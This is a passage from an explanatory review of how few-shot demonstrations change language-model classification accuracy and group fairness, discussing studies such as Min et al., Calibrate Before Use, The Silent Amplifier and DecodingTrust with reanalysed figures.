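| Model | Bias in Bios, macro-F1 | HateXplain, macro-F1 | Twitter Sentiment, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 | 82.8 → 80.0 | 64.1 → 70.0 | 60.4 → 69.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 84.6 → 84.6 | 61.3 → 69.1 | 44.8 → 54.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | 86.7 → 84.2 | 60.9 → 68.4 | 69.5 → 69.7 |
| Llama 2 13B-chat | 65.0 → 84.7 | 63.4 → 59.9 | 62.7 → 60.9 |
| Llama 2 70B-chat | 69.3 → 73.9 | 48.5 → 51.9 | 59.3 → 43.2 |
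| Alpaca 7B | 2.3 → 76.7 | 28.7 → 48.8 | 35.9 → 2.2 |
| Alpaca 13B | 29.0 → 18.2 | 27.7 → 34.9 | 21.9 → 35.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 11.5 → 74.2 | 22.3 → 31.3 | 36.9 → 55.8 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8.0 → 73.7 | 40.5 → 44.7 | 0.4 → 54.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.1 → 76.0 | 33.0 → 46.1 | 8.3 → 20.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.2 → 63.4 | 46.1 → 25.5 | 16.6 → 0.4 |
| UL2 | 19.2 → 2.5 | 53.5 → 44.3 | 58.1 → 48.2 |

(Each cell gives the zero-shot score, then the score with random demonstrations.)

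Sorting the 36 comparisons by their zero-shot score makes the pattern easier to see:

| Zero-shot macro-F1 | Comparisons | Rose | Fell | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 17 | 13 | 4 | +23.9 |
| 40 to 60 | 7 | 3 | 4 | −5.5 |
| 60 to 80 | 9 | 7 | 2 | +5.5 |
| Above 80 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1.8 |

The bands mix tasks with different chance levels, and a model with a very low score has little room to fall. Still, strong models' losses are few and small. Only three comparisons started above 80, all on the biographies, and they ended in one tie and two drops of less than three points. Those drops are probably real, because sampling error with 8,000 test biographies is only about 0.4 points, and both davinci-003 and Flan-UL2 did worse than zero-shot under all five ways of choosing demonstrations. The large losses occurred in models that already scored poorly, such as Alpaca 7B on the tweets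 and Llama 2 70B on HateXplain.

### How ten examples rescue a failing model

The scoring program searched only the first five tokens of each answer for an occupation. A base model might use those tokens to describe the job, and an instruction-tuned model might begin with "Based on the biography above". The program counted both kinds of answer as errors.

The zero-shot prompt already listed the eight occupations. The ten solved examples added a pattern, in which a biography and a list are followed by a sentence that ends with one item from the list. Even a model that follows instructions badly can continue that pattern for an eleventh biography.

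Aguirre and colleagues did not publish the outputs, but the scores fit this explanation. Without demonstrations, Alpaca 7B and Llama 2 13B both did worse on the biographies than a constant answer would have. On the tweets, Alpaca seems to have failed in the same way, but with demonstrations instead of without them. Because there were equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, Alpaca's macro-F1 of 2.2 means that only about 1% to 2% of its outputs can have contained either word, unless it systematically chose the wrong one. The demonstrations must have led it to write something else, though nobody has reported what.

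A side experiment by Aguirre and colleagues gives better evidence that the model already had the ability. They added a person's demographic group to every demonstration and to the test item. With random demonstrations, this raised Alpaca 13B's macro-F1 on the biographies from 18.2 to 78.2. Knowing someone's gender helps very little in choosing among eight occupations, so it cannot explain the 60-point gain. More likely, the extra words changed the form of the answers and let the program find labels in them.

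### The labels hardly need to be right

Demonstrations must do more than teach the answer format, because they also help when the model can't give a badly worded answer. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so every prediction was valid. They tested six language models on 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice. Each model used two prediction methods. The direct method picks the label that is most likely given the text, and the channel method picks the label that makes the text most likely.

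Their main experiment kept the texts of 16 demonstrations but replaced the labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". Nearly all models lost between 0 and 5 points of accuracy, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice questions. They still did clearly better than with no demonstrations. These small losses suggest that the models did not learn the task from the pairs of texts and labels.

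To find out what the models were using, Min and colleagues changed one feature of the demonstrations at a time:

| What they changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Texts replaced with random sentences from an unrelated corpus | 3 to 16 points lower for most models |
| Labels replaced with random English words | 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Labels removed, or texts removed, so that no pairs remained | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

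So the kind of text, the set of labels and the pairing format each contributed to the gain in accuracy, mostly without the correct answers. The extreme case was MetaICL, a model trained specifically on few-shot prompts. With the direct method, it kept 95% of its classification gain when the demonstrations paired random sentences with random labels from the right set.

This result is easy to overstate. In the classification tasks, several of the models were hardly better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much. Some drops were also much larger than the average. GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, lost nearly 14 points from random labels on a dataset of financial news, and almost 10 points across five classification datasets when every label was wrong. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 13 billion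 weights, because Min and colleagues could afford to run GPT-3 on only six datasets.

### Recognising a task and learning one

The size of the model turned out to matter. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate two ways in which a model can benefit from demonstrations. In task recognition, the model identifies a task that it can already do. In task learning, it picks up a rule linking texts to labels that it did not have before. A model that only recognises the task makes no use of which label belongs to which text. With $K$ demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, its prediction satisfies

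$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{K}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^{K}, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{K})$$

The model gives the same answer whether the prompt pairs each text with its label (left) or lists the same texts and labels separately (right).

Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning by changing the labels in the demonstrations. To isolate task recognition, they assigned labels at random. To isolate task learning, they removed every hint of the task from the prompt and replaced each label with a number, letter or symbol chosen at random for each prompt. A model that sees film reviews marked "0" and "1" must then infer from the examples which number means a good review. They tested both versions and ordinary demonstrations on 16 classification datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families.

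Averaged over the datasets, random labels gave about the same accuracy whatever the size of the model and the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance with eight of them. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both. On one dataset, which asks whether a tweet is hateful, the smallest and largest GPT-3 models had these accuracies:

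| Model | Labels | 8 demonstrations | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-3 | Random | 52% | 51% | 48% |
| Smallest GPT-3 | Abstract | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| Smallest GPT-3 | Correct | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Largest GPT-3 | Random | 56% | 56% | 57% |
| Largest GPT-3 | Abstract | 55% | 60% | 64% |
| Largest GPT-3 | Correct | 59% | 64% | 66% |

The small model learned nothing from the pairs. The large model scored 3 points higher with correct labels than with random ones when given eight demonstrations, and 9 points higher when given 32. These figures are rough because the GPT-3 tests used only 150 items per dataset, which gives each figure a standard error of about 4 points. The averages over all 16 datasets are more precise and show the same trend.

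The distinction explains much of Alpaca 7B's behaviour. Ten random biographies cover about six of the eight occupations on average, and fewer if some occupations are more common than others. If the same ten had been used for the whole test, and the model could have named only the six or so occupations in them, its macro-F1 could not have exceeded about 75, but it reached 76.7. This is not proof, because a lucky draw could have covered more occupations. But it is much more plausible that the model already associated root canals with dentists and only needed to recognise that the task was to name an occupation.

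Pan and colleagues admit that the line between recognition and learning may not be sharp. A model that seems to learn a new rule might be matching the demonstrations to a more general pattern from its training, which would be an advanced kind of recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed models through their initial training and found that the two abilities competed with each other, and that models did worse with demonstrations when the competition was stronger.

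### What examples cost a model that can already do the task

A strong instruction-tuned model recognises the task from the instruction alone, so it gains much less from the demonstrations but is still subject to their side effects. *Calibrate Before Use* describes several of these effects in GPT-3, and they can be large.

Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the most common label among the demonstrations. Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt, and it can be stronger than majority-label bias. When a prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by one negative review, GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights labelled almost 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. When the prompt contained two other reviews, one positive and one negative, accuracy was 88.5% in one order and 51.3% in the other.

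Models also copy answers from the demonstrations too often. On questions of fact, such as where a person was born, the same model gave one of the four demonstration answers 50.2% of the time, although one of them was correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the last of the four answers about twice as much as the first. Common-token bias is a separate problem that does not depend on demonstrations. On a balanced dataset, GPT-3 chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", partly because some label names are more common in ordinary text.

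Weak models have these biases too. Zhao, Wallace and their colleagues found the clearest damage in the smallest GPT-3 model they tested. A single demonstration lowered its accuracy on four of six classification datasets, and they attribute the drop to the model repeating the demonstration's label. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, gained on all six. Its zero-shot accuracies were between 22% and 72%, so it had a lot of room to improve, and the benefit of seeing the task outweighed any bias. Davinci-003 started at 82.8 on the biographies, which left so little room to improve that even a mild bias could produce a net loss.

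Such a bias might have come from how Aguirre and colleagues built their data. They balanced the test set but drew the demonstrations from training data that keeps the natural mix of occupations. Professors account for about 30% of the biographies across all 28 occupations and an even larger share of the eight used here, so a random set of ten demonstrations would include at least three professors on average, compared with about one in a set that matched the test set. A model with a majority-label bias would then predict "professor" too often. The paper gives no scores for individual occupations, so readers can't check whether davinci-003 did this.

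The same bias can help accuracy. Roughly 80% of the HateXplain test posts seem to count as toxic. If the training posts have a similar mix, random demonstrations push a model towards the label that is usually right. Some of davinci-003's 5.9-point gain on that dataset may have come from learning how common toxic posts are, and some from learning which posts the annotators considered toxic, but it is impossible to tell from the published scores how much each contributed.

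### Removing the tilt by calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* measures the tilt of a prompt with a meaningless item such as "N/A" and then divides it out. The model's label probabilities for that item, written $\hat{p}_{\text{cf}}$, ought to be equal. The probabilities $\hat{p}$ for a real item are then corrected by

$$\hat{q} = \text{softmax}(W\hat{p} + b), \qquad W = \text{diag}(\hat{p}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \quad b = 0$$

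The matrix $W$ divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the empty item. The softmax turns the results back into probabilities without changing their order, so only the division can change the predicted label.

In the paper's own example, the prompt contains one negative and one positive film review, in that order, and GPT-3 gives "N/A" a probability of 61.8% for positive and 38.2% for negative. Suppose that a lukewarm review then gets 55% for positive and 45% for negative. Without correction, the answer is "positive". With it,

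$$\frac{0.55}{0.618} = 0.89, \qquad \frac{0.45}{0.382} = 1.18$$

and the answer changes to "negative". The review looked positive only because this prompt makes everything look positive, and this review less so than a meaningless string. With two labels, the correction amounts to moving the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. For another prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that the best possible threshold was 68%, at which the supposedly confused model was right 94% of the time. The model had ranked the reviews well and drawn the line in the wrong place.

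Calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points across the paper's tasks. The next table shows the four datasets on which the smallest model lost accuracy from its first demonstration:

| Dataset | Smallest GPT-3, uncorrected | Smallest GPT-3, calibrated | Largest GPT-3, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 44.7 → 33.0 | 63.2 → 59.6 | 43.9 → 62.1 |
| TREC (question types) | 31.0 → 24.3 | 38.8 → 36.8 | 47.4 → 57.7 |
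| CB (whether one text implies another) | 44.6 → 33.8 | 50.0 → 33.0 | 30.4 → 50.9 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 36.0 → 25.9 | 38.7 → 61.6 | 22.0 → 79.3 |

(Each cell gives accuracy with no demonstrations, then with one.)

When both scores are calibrated, adding one demonstration still lowers accuracy on three of the four datasets, although the drops on AGNews and TREC are smaller than the variation between different choices of the demonstration. The paper's claim that calibration removes the drop in three of the four cases holds only if one compares the calibrated score with one demonstration to the uncalibrated score with none. Much of the benefit of calibration therefore comes from correcting the model's preference for certain label names, which exists even without demonstrations.

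The correction also does little for a model that is already accurate. With eight demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model classified 95.6% of film reviews correctly before calibration and 95.3% after it. The method depends on "N/A" being a good stand-in for a neutral item. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes later variants that estimate the bias from random words in the task's own texts, or from a whole batch of test items, because the original can estimate the bias poorly when an item has several sentences. All of these methods need the label probabilities, so they do not work when a service returns only text.

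### Newer models and reasoning models

Order and balance still affect newer models, but the effects look smaller. In almost 10,000 experiments, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.3 70B the same demonstrations in different orders. Changing the order moved the average F1 score on a dataset by less than three points for Llama 3.3 70B, and by up to seven points, on a sarcasm dataset, for Llama 3.1 8B. These scores are averages over ten sets of demonstrations, so scores for single prompts must vary more, and the comparison with the extreme GPT-3 cases is not exact.

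The most careful studies of whether strong models still gain from demonstrations have been in mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested demonstrations that include worked solutions, known as chain-of-thought prompting. They first found a scoring error much like the five-token problem. The prompt required the final answer in a box, but widely used evaluation software scored the last number in the output instead. The software therefore marked many correct zero-shot answers wrong, while the demonstrations led models to end with the answer. Much of the apparent benefit of examples came from this change in where the answer appeared.

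Zero-shot prompts beat every few-shot prompt in Cheng and colleagues' first comparison, which was uneven because they corrected only the zero-shot scores. Later tests applied the correction to all prompts, and eight demonstrations still gave results about equal to or below zero-shot for recent models such as Qwen2.5 72B, with occasional gains of around 0.2 points. Older or very small models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, did improve significantly. Since the corrected scoring had removed the advantage of format, the demonstrations must have given these models something more, probably solution steps that they could not produce by themselves.

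Another test suggests why the strong models did not gain accuracy. Cheng and colleagues replaced half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX", and Qwen2.5 72B still solved about as many problems as before, sometimes slightly more. The model was therefore largely ignoring the content of the demonstrations, which explains why they did not help it but not why examples sometimes lower a strong model's accuracy.

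DeepSeek-R1 is one strong model that does worse with examples. It is a reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long series of steps before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and advises users to describe the problem and state the output format instead. The paper gives no figures or explanation for this. Few-shot prompts may hurt because they differ from the prompts used in training. R1-Zero, the experimental model that came before R1, was trained on questions in a fixed template, without solved examples. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

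*Absurd World* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems that change the rules of the real world. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 solved all of them without examples and between 88% and 98% with examples, depending on the rules. Under one set of rules, Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped from 89% to 67% when given examples, and Gemma 2 27B solved only 7% with them. Qwen2.5 72B stayed between 97% and 100% throughout. Models of similar strength thus reacted very differently, so it is hard to attribute the losses to strength itself. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) varied the number of examples from zero to five on hard problems that combine logic and arithmetic, and found that adding more did not reliably help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

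Classification differs from reasoning problems because the answer is a short label, with no steps to imitate. The closest evidence for classification comes from *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), which sorted software requirements into functional ones (what a program should do) and non-functional ones (such as how fast it should be). Some of the models tested, which included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, became less accurate when the prompt contained too many examples, even relevant ones. The paper calls this over-prompting. The best results came from a moderate number of well-chosen examples. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that the performance of Llama 3.3 70B instead dropped sharply with the first few examples and partly recovered with more. A comparison of zero examples with only one other number, such as ten, can miss both patterns.

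### Where examples still help

Demonstrations help most when they include information missing from the instruction. The most basic example is the format of the answer, which even large models can need help with. Szczęsny and colleagues excluded Llama 3.3 70B from part of their comparison because, without examples, it often failed to give a coherent answer on the sarcasm dataset. With examples, it scored around 0.84. An explicit description of the output format, which DeepSeek-AI recommends, might have worked as well, but Szczęsny and colleagues did not test this.

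Labels are harder to predict when they depend on the habits of the people who assigned them. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested three zero-shot models on classifying reports of attacks by type. For bombings, which reports usually describe with words like "explosion", Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 0.95, almost the same as models fine-tuned on labelled reports. For the category "Unknown", the three zero-shot models scored between 0.03 and 0.09, while the fine-tuned models scored 0.61 and 0.65. Human coders had used "Unknown" for whatever did not fit elsewhere, and a model cannot work out which reports those were from knowledge about attacks alone. The fine-tuned models' scores show that labelled reports contain the missing information. But fine-tuning used far more of them than fit into a short prompt, so it is unclear whether ten demonstrations would be enough.

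Hate speech is probably a case of this kind. Annotators disagree about what counts as offensive, so a model can interpret a post correctly and still misjudge how strictly they labeled it. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) gave a recent zero-shot model the official HateXplain label definitions and had it sort posts into the original three categories. The model's macro-F1 was only 55.6. On the same posts, an earlier study reported 56.0 for a prompted language model and 64.0 for its own method. The definitions evidently don't capture all of the annotators' standards, which would explain why davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and Flan-UL2 all gained between 5 and 8 points from demonstrations on HateXplain but nothing on the biographies, where people agree on what the occupation labels mean.

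Demonstrations can also help with rare labels if they include examples of them. In a dataset of tweets labeled by emotion, only 9% expressed optimism, so randomly chosen demonstrations often included few or no optimistic tweets. When Szczęsny and colleagues used the same number of demonstrations for every emotion, the F1 score for optimism rose from 0.57 to 0.60–0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.44 to about 0.50 for Mixtral. Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest of the three, started at 0.62, and its score barely changed.

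Strong models can also benefit from examples when the task is unfamiliar. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0, with and without its reasoning mode, on algebra problems outside the usual distribution. Both versions generally improved with examples, but the gains levelled off at around 10 examples, and accuracy mostly declined beyond 50.

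## How can examples make a classifier treat groups less equally?

Demonstrations can widen the gap between groups in at least three ways. They may teach the model something more useful for one group's items than for another's. They may show one group mostly with one label, so that the model uses group membership to predict the label. And because a prompt holds only a few demonstrations, a random draw can happen to disadvantage one group. Experiments give some support to all three, but the harm they show comes mainly from extreme prompts and unlucky draws, and much less from the average prompt.

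### Uneven gains, pairings and bad luck

Examples can help one group more than another even if they contain no prejudice. Suppose a classifier recognises 60% of the physicians among both men and women, and adding ten examples raises this to 90% for men and 80% for women. The classifier now recognises more physicians of both sexes, but 1-GAP for physicians has fallen from 100 to 90. The same could happen with tweets if all the examples were in Standard American English and contained cues to sentiment that were rarer in African-American English.

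Examples may make small base models treat groups less equally. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, used three such models to predict from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without demonstrations, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B were right exactly half the time on a balanced test set and showed no gap between Black and white people, as would a model that always gives the same answer. Four demonstrations, one for each combination of race and income, raised their accuracy to 66.3% and 64.7%. Their equalized odds gap, the larger of the racial differences in true and false positive rates, rose to 12 and 11 points. These gaps cannot be explained by a link between race and income in the prompt, because the demonstrations paired each race equally with high and low income. Chance might explain at least part of them,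 since Gemma 2 2B's gap was only 3 points with eight balanced demonstrations.

If a prompt contains ten example biographies in which all the professors are men and all the teachers are women, the pronouns predict the label as well as the rest of the text does, and the prompt doesn't indicate which the model should use. Researchers call this link between gender and occupation a spurious correlation because it holds in the examples but isn't a sound basis for the task.

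Randomly drawn examples can link a group to a label by chance. Suppose that half the men and half the women in a pool have the positive label, and that a prompt contains five men and five women drawn at random. In about 34% of draws, the shares of men and women with the positive label will differ by at least 40 percentage points. With 16 men and 16 women, this happens in only 2% of draws. The examples also differ by chance in wording, difficulty and order.

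### A direct test of amplification

In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether demonstrations amplify a model's bias. They built a dataset, EEC-paraphrase, from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, whose sentences follow simple templates such as "He feels happy". They filled the templates with pronouns or first names that suggest a gender and a race, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the results as more natural sentences. The task is to label each sentence with anger, fear, joy or sadness. Of the 8,640 sentences, 400 served as the pool of demonstrations and 200 as a development set.

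The models were GPT-Neo, GPT-J, three sizes of OPT and the Llama 2 chat models with up to 70 billion weights. All of them date from 2021 to 2023, so the results say little about how current models behave. Guo and colleagues used 18 demonstrations per prompt and compared four selection strategies:

- random choice;
- similarity to the sentence being classified;
- perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model;
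- a determinantal point process, a statistical method for picking relevant demonstrations that differ from one another.

They ran each strategy with many random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. If the eight combinations of gender and emotion are equally common in the pool, 58% of random draws will miss at least one combination, even with 18 demonstrations per draw.

Guo and colleagues compare two groups, $s_1$ and $s_2$, on three measures. MaxTG is one minus 1-GAP, with emotions in place of occupations. AvgGF and MaxFG are defined as follows:

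$$\text{AvgGF} = \bigl|P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid s_1) - P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid s_2)\bigr|$$

$$\text{MaxFG} = \max_{\hat{y}\neq y}\,\bigl|P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid y, s_1) - P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid y, s_2)\bigr|$$

AvgGF is the difference in overall accuracy, and MaxFG is the widest gap in any particular mistake, such as labelling a sad sentence "fear".

An accurate prompt can still treat groups unequally. With GPT-J, choosing examples at random or by perplexity gave almost the same mean accuracy, 84% and 83%, but mean AvgGF was 0.04 with random choice and 0.09 with perplexity. But the two strategies that raised GPT-J's accuracy above 90%, similarity and the determinantal point process, also had the lowest mean scores on all three measures.

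### Sad women and sad men

The most striking case in the paper is OPT-6.7B, whose recall changed as follows when it received demonstrations:

| Emotion | Recall for women | Recall for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.55 → 0.66 | 0.87 → 0.57 | 0.32 → 0.09 |
| Fear | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Joy | 0.83 → 1.00 | 0.65 → 1.00 | 0.18 → 0.00 |
| Sadness | 0.52 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.42 | 0.16 → 0.46 |

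(Each cell gives the zero-shot value, then the few-shot value. The gaps are calculated from the published recalls.)

Adding demonstrations turned a modest advantage for men on sadness into a large advantage for women. The model then labelled 54% of the sad sentences about men "fear", compared with 8% of those about women. The gap shrank for the other three emotions and vanished for two of them, fear and joy. The mean of the four gaps fell from 0.21 to 0.14, but the widest gap, which determines MaxTG, rose from 0.32 to 0.46.

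In the same table, recall averaged over the four emotions rose by 16 points for women and fell by one for men. If the emotions were equally common in the test, the gap in overall accuracy between women and men grew from about 3 points to 14.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations strengthened spurious correlations, and they cite earlier work on the stereotype of sad women and angry men. The sadness row fits that stereotype, but the anger row does not, since the model recognised far fewer angry men with demonstrations than without. The share of sentences about women that the model wrongly labelled "sad" also did not rise for anger, fear or joy. Another explanation is that this draw of demonstrations contained fearful men and few or no sad ones. The paper does not list the demonstrations, so readers cannot tell whether the results reflect a stereotype or an accidental pairing.

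### The worst seed and the average seed

Guo and colleagues examined OPT-6.7B closely because its scores fluctuated most, and the few-shot prompt in the table produced the model's worst result or close to it. Across all seeds with random demonstrations, its MaxTG averaged 0.18 and peaked at 0.47. The claim that demonstrations amplify bias is based mainly on such peaks. For seven models, the paper charts how the worst-seed and mean scores changed from zero-shot prompts to random demonstrations. The worst-seed changes in MaxTG and MaxFG ranged from about −0.1 to 0.1, so the worst case got worse for some models and better for others.

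The means are more favourable. The scale for the change in mean MaxTG goes down to −0.10 and the one for mean MaxFG to −0.05, but neither goes up to 0.05. So no model's mean rose by as much as 0.05 on either measure, and some fell by more than that. Mean AvgGF moved in both directions. On average, random demonstrations seem to have reduced the wider gaps in recall and in particular mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, *In-Context Examples Fuel Bias in Large Language Models*.

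If results vary more, the worst case can get worse even as the average improves. A hypothetical zero-shot prompt whose MaxTG averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, would have a MaxTG of around 0.26 on the worst of 20 seeds. Random demonstrations with OPT-6.7B had a mean MaxTG of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so the worst of 20 would be around 0.35, even though the average is slightly fairer.

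Some of the variation does not come from the demonstrations. Guo and colleagues also report a worst seed for zero-shot prompts, which contain no demonstrations, so the seed most likely changed the test sentences as well. These test samples seem to have been small. The smallest nonzero shares in the OPT-6.7B results are 0.04, or one sentence in about 25, as expected if the test used the 200 development sentences, split by gender and emotion. With samples that small, a classifier that is 82% accurate for every group would show an AvgGF of about 0.04 and a MaxTG of about 0.16 by chance alone. In the paper's main table, random demonstrations gave all four models a mean AvgGF of 0.04 and a mean MaxTG between 0.14 and 0.18. The average few-shot prompt may therefore have produced almost no real gender gap.

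The 0.46 gap for sadness is harder to attribute to chance. With 25 sentences per gender, its standard error would be about 0.12, so the gap is too large to be ordinary sampling error, even allowing for its selection from many seeds and four emotions. Peaks like this matter in practice because a company that draws 18 demonstrations once and puts them into every request will apply the same draw to everyone it classifies. A good average over other draws won't help the men whom the model misclassifies with that prompt.

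### Demonstrations that link sex to income

To test whether a pairing does harm, researchers have to control it. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did this with Adult, the census dataset that Tenorio and colleagues also used. It described each person in words and put 32 demonstrations in the prompt, the most that would fit at the time. The strength of the pairing is the difference between the shares of high earners among the men and the women in the prompt:

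$$b = P(Y=1 \mid \text{man}) - P(Y=1 \mid \text{woman})$$

At $b=0$, high incomes are equally common among the men and women in the prompt. At $b=1$, every man has a high income and no woman does. In the test set of 200 people, the same share of men and women had high incomes, so a gap in the predictions could not reflect a real difference in income.

| Model | Measure | Zero-shot | $b=0$ | $b=0.5$ | $b=1$ |
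|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Demographic parity gap | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Equalized odds gap | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | Demographic parity gap | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 | Equalized odds gap | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The most extreme pairing clearly made both models less fair than balanced demonstrations did. A difference of 0.5, which is already large, had almost no effect. Compared with no demonstrations, even the extreme pairing did limited damage. GPT-4's gaps grew by 7 or 8 points, while GPT-3.5 was equally fair on one measure and fairer on the other. With about 100 people of each sex, a parity gap has a standard error of up to 7 points, so the small differences in the table are not reliable. The experiment is fairly reassuring about ordinary random draws, because five men and five women with random labels have a difference of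 1 in only one draw in 500.

Accuracy rose as the pairing became stronger, from 61.5% to 70.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 72.0% to 79.0% for GPT-4, so anyone who chose among these prompts by accuracy would have picked the least fair one.

*DecodingTrust* also varied the number of balanced demonstrations, but the published comparison overstates their benefit. For a test set in which $b$ was supposedly 0.5, it gives GPT-3.5 a parity gap of 0.46 with no demonstrations, 0.25 with 16 and 0.19 with 32. For GPT-4 the gaps are 0.71, 0.38 and 0.30. The zero-shot figures almost certainly come from a different test set, one with $b=1$. If every man has a high income and no woman does, and the sexes are equally numerous, the parity gap must equal twice the accuracy minus one:

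$$2 \times 0.730 - 1 = 0.46, \qquad 2 \times 0.855 - 1 = 0.71$$

Both zero-shot results match this rule exactly, and none of the few-shot results do. Another table in the same work lists a zero-shot gap of 0.31 for GPT-3.5 at $b=0.5$. In a fair comparison, that model's gap therefore still falls, from 0.31 to 0.19, but by less than half as much as published.

### Later experiments on the make-up of the prompt

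In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 16 demonstrations on six tasks, each pairing one of three datasets with sex, race or age. One set of demonstrations was balanced, with half from the disadvantaged group and half having the favourable label. In another, one-sided set, all the demonstrations came from the disadvantaged group and had the favourable label. Switching from the balanced set to the one-sided set widened the parity gap between the sexes from 1.5 to 18.3 points when the model predicted whether defendants would reoffend, but narrowed it from 15.6 to 12.8 points when the model predicted income.

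Li and colleagues also took demonstrations from the disadvantaged group with unfavourable labels and changed the labels to favourable. If the model only copied the pairing of group and label, this should have helped the disadvantaged group. Compared with random demonstrations, the gap grew on four of the six tasks and shrank on two. The study reports only the size of each gap, not its direction, so some of the wider gaps may have favoured the disadvantaged group. The false labels also reduced accuracy. In predictions of reoffending by race, it fell from 63.0% with random demonstrations to 43.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

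The labels paired with each group had a more predictable effect when the demonstrations resembled the person being classified. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) used each person's nearest neighbours in the data as demonstrations, labelled them with the model's own zero-shot predictions, and set the share of positive labels separately for men and women. Using more positive labels in the prompts for classifying women raised the share of women who received a positive prediction, until it exceeded the share of men who did. Random demonstrations produced no such trend.

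The experiment aimed to reduce unfairness, but the same mechanism could create it. A program that retrieves similar records will tend to show the model women when it classifies a woman. If women in the data have fewer positive labels, the examples in her prompt will too. Because the model tends to repeat the most common label, this puts women in particular at a disadvantage. This can happen even if no single prompt contains a contrast between men and women.

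Examples that show only one group can make a model more likely to misclassify members of another. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave models that read both images and text up to eight examples showing only men, only women, or a mixture. In one task, the model saw a picture of two people, such as a doctor and a patient, and had to refer to the doctor with "his" or "her". Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women when given eight male examples, and for 9.7% when given eight female ones.

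The effect is very large, but in this task the model's answer is itself a gender. Eight pictures of men all have the label "his", so label bias could produce the result by itself. When the models instead answered questions about pictures, with gender words removed from the test questions, male and female demonstrations led to nearly the same errors. The difference in error rate between pictures of men and pictures of women varied by at most 1.8 points across the sets of demonstrations. Xiang and colleagues tested only three models on this task, with five draws per setting, and results for images may not carry over to text. Still, sorting biographies by occupation or posts by toxicity is more like answering such questions than like choosing a pronoun. Showing mostly men may therefore matter little for these tasks unless the men's labels also differ from the women's.

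### Separating presence from content

Moving from a zero-shot to a few-shot prompt makes the prompt longer and changes its form, but it also adds particular people with particular labels. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) used a third condition to separate these two kinds of change. Its method can be applied to few-shot classifiers, but its numbers cannot, because it studied cognitive biases such as the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long a task will take) rather than demographic bias, and added messages from a user rather than labelled examples.

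They measured the strength of a model's bias with no earlier message ($m_\varnothing$), after a neutral message ($m_n$) and after a message that expressed a cognitive bias ($m_b$). The total change then splits into an effect of the message's presence and an effect of its content:

$$|m_b| - |m_\varnothing| = \underbrace{\bigl(|m_n| - |m_\varnothing|\bigr)}_{\text{presence}} + \underbrace{\bigl(|m_b| - |m_n|\bigr)}_{\text{content}}$$

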